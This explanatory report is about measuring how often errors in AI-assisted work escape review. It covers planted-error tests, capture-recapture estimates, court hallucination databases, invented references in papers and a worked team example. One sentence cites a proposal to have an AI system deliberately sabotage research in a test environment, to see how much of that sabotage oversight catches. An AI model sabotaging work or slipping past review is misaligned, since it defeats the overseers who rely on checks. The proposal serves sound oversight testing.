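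Undercover tests in the United States have had far worse results. In 2015, investigators carried mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, according to *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015). Fortune (2017) reported a failure rate of around 80% in a later round. These results show that catching 88% of planted images doesn't prove that a checkpoint stops 88% of weapons. However, the gap doesn't measure how much projection overstates a screener's skill, because the undercover tests involved different airports and people who were trying to beat the whole checkpoint. DHS OIG's *Covert Testing of TSA’s Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017), the official summary of the later round, identifies weaknesses in the equipment as well as in the screeners' performance.

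The scores are probably somewhat too high, partly because some of the images are unrealistic. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of the images, and they considered 34% unrealistic. The share was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for threats inside a bag. Some objects seemed to pass through other items, and some guns lay where no attacker would put them. The researchers still consider the scores useful for comparing screeners, because people who do well on planted images also tend to do well on a separate certification test.

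Planting errors also changes the behaviour it measures. Airports insert fake threats into X-ray images partly because screeners miss more threats when threats are rare, and partly to give screeners frequent feedback, which they would otherwise lack. If an office planted errors during only one week a year, its staff would probably check better that week than in the other 51.

Along with the detection rate, an office should record false alarms, which are correct outputs that its reviewers reject. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* sets out the four possible outcomes of a screener's decision: the screener can stop or pass a dangerous bag, and can stop or pass a harmless one.

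An office can make planted errors realistic by copying ones its audits have found. It should include omissions and wrong assumptions as well as wrong figures, and automatically block every planted error from reaching a customer. Chan and colleagues propose a more demanding version for AI companies, in which a company would instruct an AI system to sabotage research in a test environment and measure how many attempts its oversight catches.

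A team can also test its reviewers on real errors. Experts audit a random sample first but keep the results to themselves until the ordinary reviewers have finished. If the experts found 30 wrong outputs and the reviewers caught 24 of them, the detection rate was about 80%. This avoids artificial errors, but with only 30 real ones, the true rate could be anywhere from about 61% to 92%. The experts also have to correct any errors the reviewers missed before anyone uses the outputs.

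### How can anyone count errors that nobody found?

Two people who review the same documents independently can estimate how many errors they both missed. Suppose the first finds 20 errors and the second finds 15, with 10 in common. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's 20, which suggests that the second finds about half of all errors. The total would then be about 30. Together the reviewers found 25, so about five remain.

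Estimated total = first reviewer's errors × second reviewer's errors ÷ errors both found

Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many turn up in a second catch. The calculation assumes that every error is equally easy to find and that one reviewer's chance of finding an error doesn't depend on whether the other reviewer found it.

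Shared blind spots violate that assumption and make the estimate too low. Suppose there are 40 errors, and each reviewer catches 90% of the 20 obvious ones but only 10% of the 20 subtle ones. Each finds about 20 errors, and about 16 of them are the same. The formula then gives a total of about 24, which implies that the reviewers missed only one error between them, when they missed about 16. Reviewers who find mostly the same errors may be thorough, or they may both be missing the subtle ones.

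Song's experiment with planted errors, described earlier, can be used to test the method because the true number of errors was known. Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 found by both. The formula gives a total of about 102, but Song had planted 150. Someone who relied on the estimate would have thought that 17 errors remained unfound, instead of 65. The underestimate is likely to be worse with two copies of one model, since *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* cites evidence that agents built on the same model tend to fail together.

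The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer concentrates on figures and the other on wording, they will find few of the same errors, and that small overlap will inflate the estimate of how many errors both missed. The method works best when both reviewers look for everything but differ in training and use different evidence. Even then, it is safer to treat the result as a probable minimum.

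### What do court records show?

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps the best-known public record of AI errors that users failed to catch. His database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists court decisions about hallucinations, which are false statements or sources that a model presents as real. It mainly covers cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material, not the larger number of fake citations in court filings. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the database contained 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026 and 2,334 by late November.

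People have drawn opposite conclusions from this database within a few months. In July, Langham (2026) counted 524 US cases from 2025 and 668 so far from 2026, and described a "rapid acceleration of errors". In November, Robert reported that the quarterly count worldwide was falling, from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools for the decline, and doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered.

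Part of the decline may disappear as Charlotin adds more cases. The database grew by 879 cases between mid-May and late November. If the second quarter's cases were spread evenly, only about 700 of the additions date from that period, so about 175 must be older decisions added late. The counts for the latest quarters will probably grow in the same way. Even a lasting decline could have causes other than better tools. Lawyers may check citations more carefully after seeing colleagues fined, or judges may have stopped mentioning fake citations in their decisions.

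The count also can't show how often AI-assisted filings contain invented material, because nobody knows how many filings are AI-assisted. The number of pending cases can't be used instead. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports that 633,000 civil cases were pending in US federal courts in 2025, and dividing Langham's 524 cases by that number gives about one in 1,200. But Langham's count isn't limited to federal civil cases, one case can involve dozens of filings, and many filings involve no AI. The 524 also leaves out every fake citation that no court noticed, so the true error rate of AI-assisted filings could be far higher or lower than one in 1,200.

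The same gap makes it hard to say who makes mistakes most often. Matthew Lee, a barrister, keeps a British list that reached 100 entries in October, including suspected and disputed cases. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), people representing themselves account for 64% of entries and lawyers for 18%. Lee warns that these figures don't show how the two groups' error rates compare. If people representing themselves also file most of the AI-assisted documents, their error rate could be no higher than the lawyers'.

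### Can other incident records provide a rate?

Consulting firms have made the same kind of error. In 2025, Deloitte Australia agreed to refund part of its fee for a government report with apparent AI errors, including references that didn't exist and an invented quotation from a court. In June 2026, *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...* (Hale, 2026) described a similar case at KPMG. These cases show that such errors can get past a large firm's checks, but not how often, because nobody has published how many reports the firms wrote with AI or audited a random sample of them. Journalists also have more reason to investigate a famous firm than a small one.

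AI incident databases, which collect reports of failures involving AI, have the same limitation. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* recommends using these reports to classify the causes of failures, but not to estimate failure rates. Its analysis of driverless cars in California shows how much a denominator, such as distance driven, can change the conclusions. Between December 2017 and November 2019, four companies reported how often their test cars left self-driving mode and how far they drove.

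| Company | Exits from self-driving mode | Exits per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 |

Waymo had the most exits but the lowest rate, because its cars drove much further. Zoox had about a quarter as many exits but seven times Waymo's rate. Cruise and Pony AI also improved clearly over the two years. Waymo seemed to improve slightly, but the trend was no longer distinguishable from chance once the analysis allowed for more month-to-month variation in exits than a simple model assumes.

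Even these rates miss some failures. If a car does something dangerous and no one takes over, the incident isn't counted, just as an AI error that no reviewer notices doesn't appear in an office's records. For AI agents, the paper suggests using hours of work or the number of actions instead of miles. It finds that the field still lacks a shared collection of real failures that also records how much people used each system.

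### Do scientific references offer a better measure?

References are unusually easy to audit, because a computer can look up whether a work exists. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some genuine references never match a database, for instance because of formatting problems, so the researchers took the share that failed to match before language models became popular as a baseline. They attributed the increase above it to AI. For August 2025, this gave the following estimates:

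| Collection of papers | Share of references invented | Invented references that month |
|---|---|---|
| SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities) | 1.91% | 767 |
| arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing) | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| PubMed Central (biomedical journals) | 0.27% | 8,140 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 0.21% | 478 |

PubMed Central had the most invented references, but its rate was a seventh of SSRN's, so counts alone don't show where the problem is worst. The study also gives rough figures for how many invented references go undetected. About 79% got past arXiv's moderators, who don't systematically check references. Of those in bioRxiv papers later published in journals, 85% remained in the published version.

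The study comes closer to the four series than any court record, but it doesn't show how well authors check the references AI gives them. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments in which models invented between 20% and 91% of the references they gave. At the 20% rate, if authors took 2% of all their references from a model and checked none, 0.4% of references would be invented, almost exactly arXiv's rate. The result would be the same if they took 20% from it and caught 90% of the invented ones. To tell careless authors from careful ones, researchers would need to know how many references came from AI.

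That error rate also depends on how authors use the tools. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), an audit of 69,557 citations from ten models, found that accuracy rose from 16.5% to 95.6% when at least three models gave the same citation. Authors who compared models could avoid most fakes before checking references by hand.

Invented references may become harder to count as they spread. Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference as real if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited the same title. An invented reference would pass this test if enough authors copied it, and the researchers found that a growing number of unmatched references already appear in Google Scholar. Their measure also misses real papers that don't support the claim they are cited for, which they believe is a more common problem. Misleading citations could therefore increase even if the rate of invented references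 fell.

### What could organisations record?

Chan and colleagues propose a record that would cover most of the four series. A company would randomly sample code changes, data analyses and other AI output. For each item, the company would record whether a person reviewed it, how thoroughly, and how much AI helped with the review. It would also record any defects found, how serious each one was, and whether someone found it during review, between review and use, or only afterwards. Defects in the last two groups escaped review, and Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how often errors introduced by AI do so.

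Such a record is easy to misread. Reviewers tend to look hardest at risky work, so closely reviewed outputs may contain more defects than the rest, which would make careful review seem harmful. A company could avoid this by randomly assigning the level of review for a small part of its low-risk work. Newer outputs will also seem better than older ones because people have had less time to find their defects. Comparing all outputs at the same age, such as 90 days after release, removes that advantage.

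The proposal also includes software that tracks how researchers divide their time, including how long they spend reviewing AI output. This would be more accurate than asking them, but it raises privacy concerns and can't measure how hard someone is concentrating.

Outsiders may never see companies' records of defects, which are the most useful figures. Chan and colleagues rate these records as the hardest of their oversight measures for companies to set up, and as commercially sensitive because they could reveal poor quality control. They list four other measures, including AI's role in important decisions, as promising candidates for confidential reports to governments, but not defect records. Companies might accept reporting defects if governments published only industry-wide totals, but they would first have to agree on what counts as a defect.

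### What would the figures look like for one team?

Each quarter, a team that uses AI to draft memos for clients could plant errors in 40 drafts that never reach a client and have experts audit 300 others.

| | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memos sent | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,200 | 3,000 |
| Share wrong before checking | 10% | 9% | 8% | 7% |
| Share checked | 90% | 90% | 85% | 80% |
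| Review time per checked memo | 12 min | 9 min | 6 min | 4 min |
| Planted errors caught, out of 40 | 32 | 28 | 22 | 16 |
| Detection rate | 80% | 70% | 55% | 40% |
| Estimated escaped errors | 28 | 50 | 94 | 143 |
| Escaped errors per 100 memos | 2.8 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| Errors reported by clients | 7 | 10 | 14 | 17 |

The rate of escaped errors has risen by 70%, but a manager without the audits and planted errors would see only good news. The team sends three times as many memos, each review takes a third of the time, and clients report 0.57 errors per 100 memos, down from 0.70. Clients now notice a smaller share of the escaped errors, perhaps because the remaining errors are subtler.

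Review time and the detection rate fall together, which is the clearest warning. The drop from 32 planted errors caught to 28 could easily be chance, but a drop to 22 probably isn't, so the team has good reason to act by the third quarter. If it had kept its original checking standard, it would have missed about 59 errors in the fourth quarter instead of 143.

The tool's improvement is less certain because, with 300 drafts in each audit, the fall in its error rate from 10% to 7% could be due to chance. If the true rate had stayed at 10%, about 204 errors would have escaped in the fourth quarter, so the uncertainty is no reason to delay.

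The same drop in review time can be harmless. Suppose that by the fourth quarter the tool links every figure to the page it came from. Reviewers no longer have to search for sources, so they take four minutes per memo and still catch 32 of the 40 planted errors. With the other figures unchanged, about 76 errors escape, or 2.5 per 100 memos, slightly fewer than the original 2.8. The total is higher than before only because the team sends more memos.

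The team would still have to make sure that its planted errors weren't all ones that links expose. Reviewers who click through every figure might catch wrong numbers as well as before but overlook a missing warning. Experts could help settle this by auditing 300 memos that had already passed the checks. They should find about eight wrong memos if the planted errors are representative. If they find 20, the 80% detection rate is too high, and the faster reviews may be letting more errors through.
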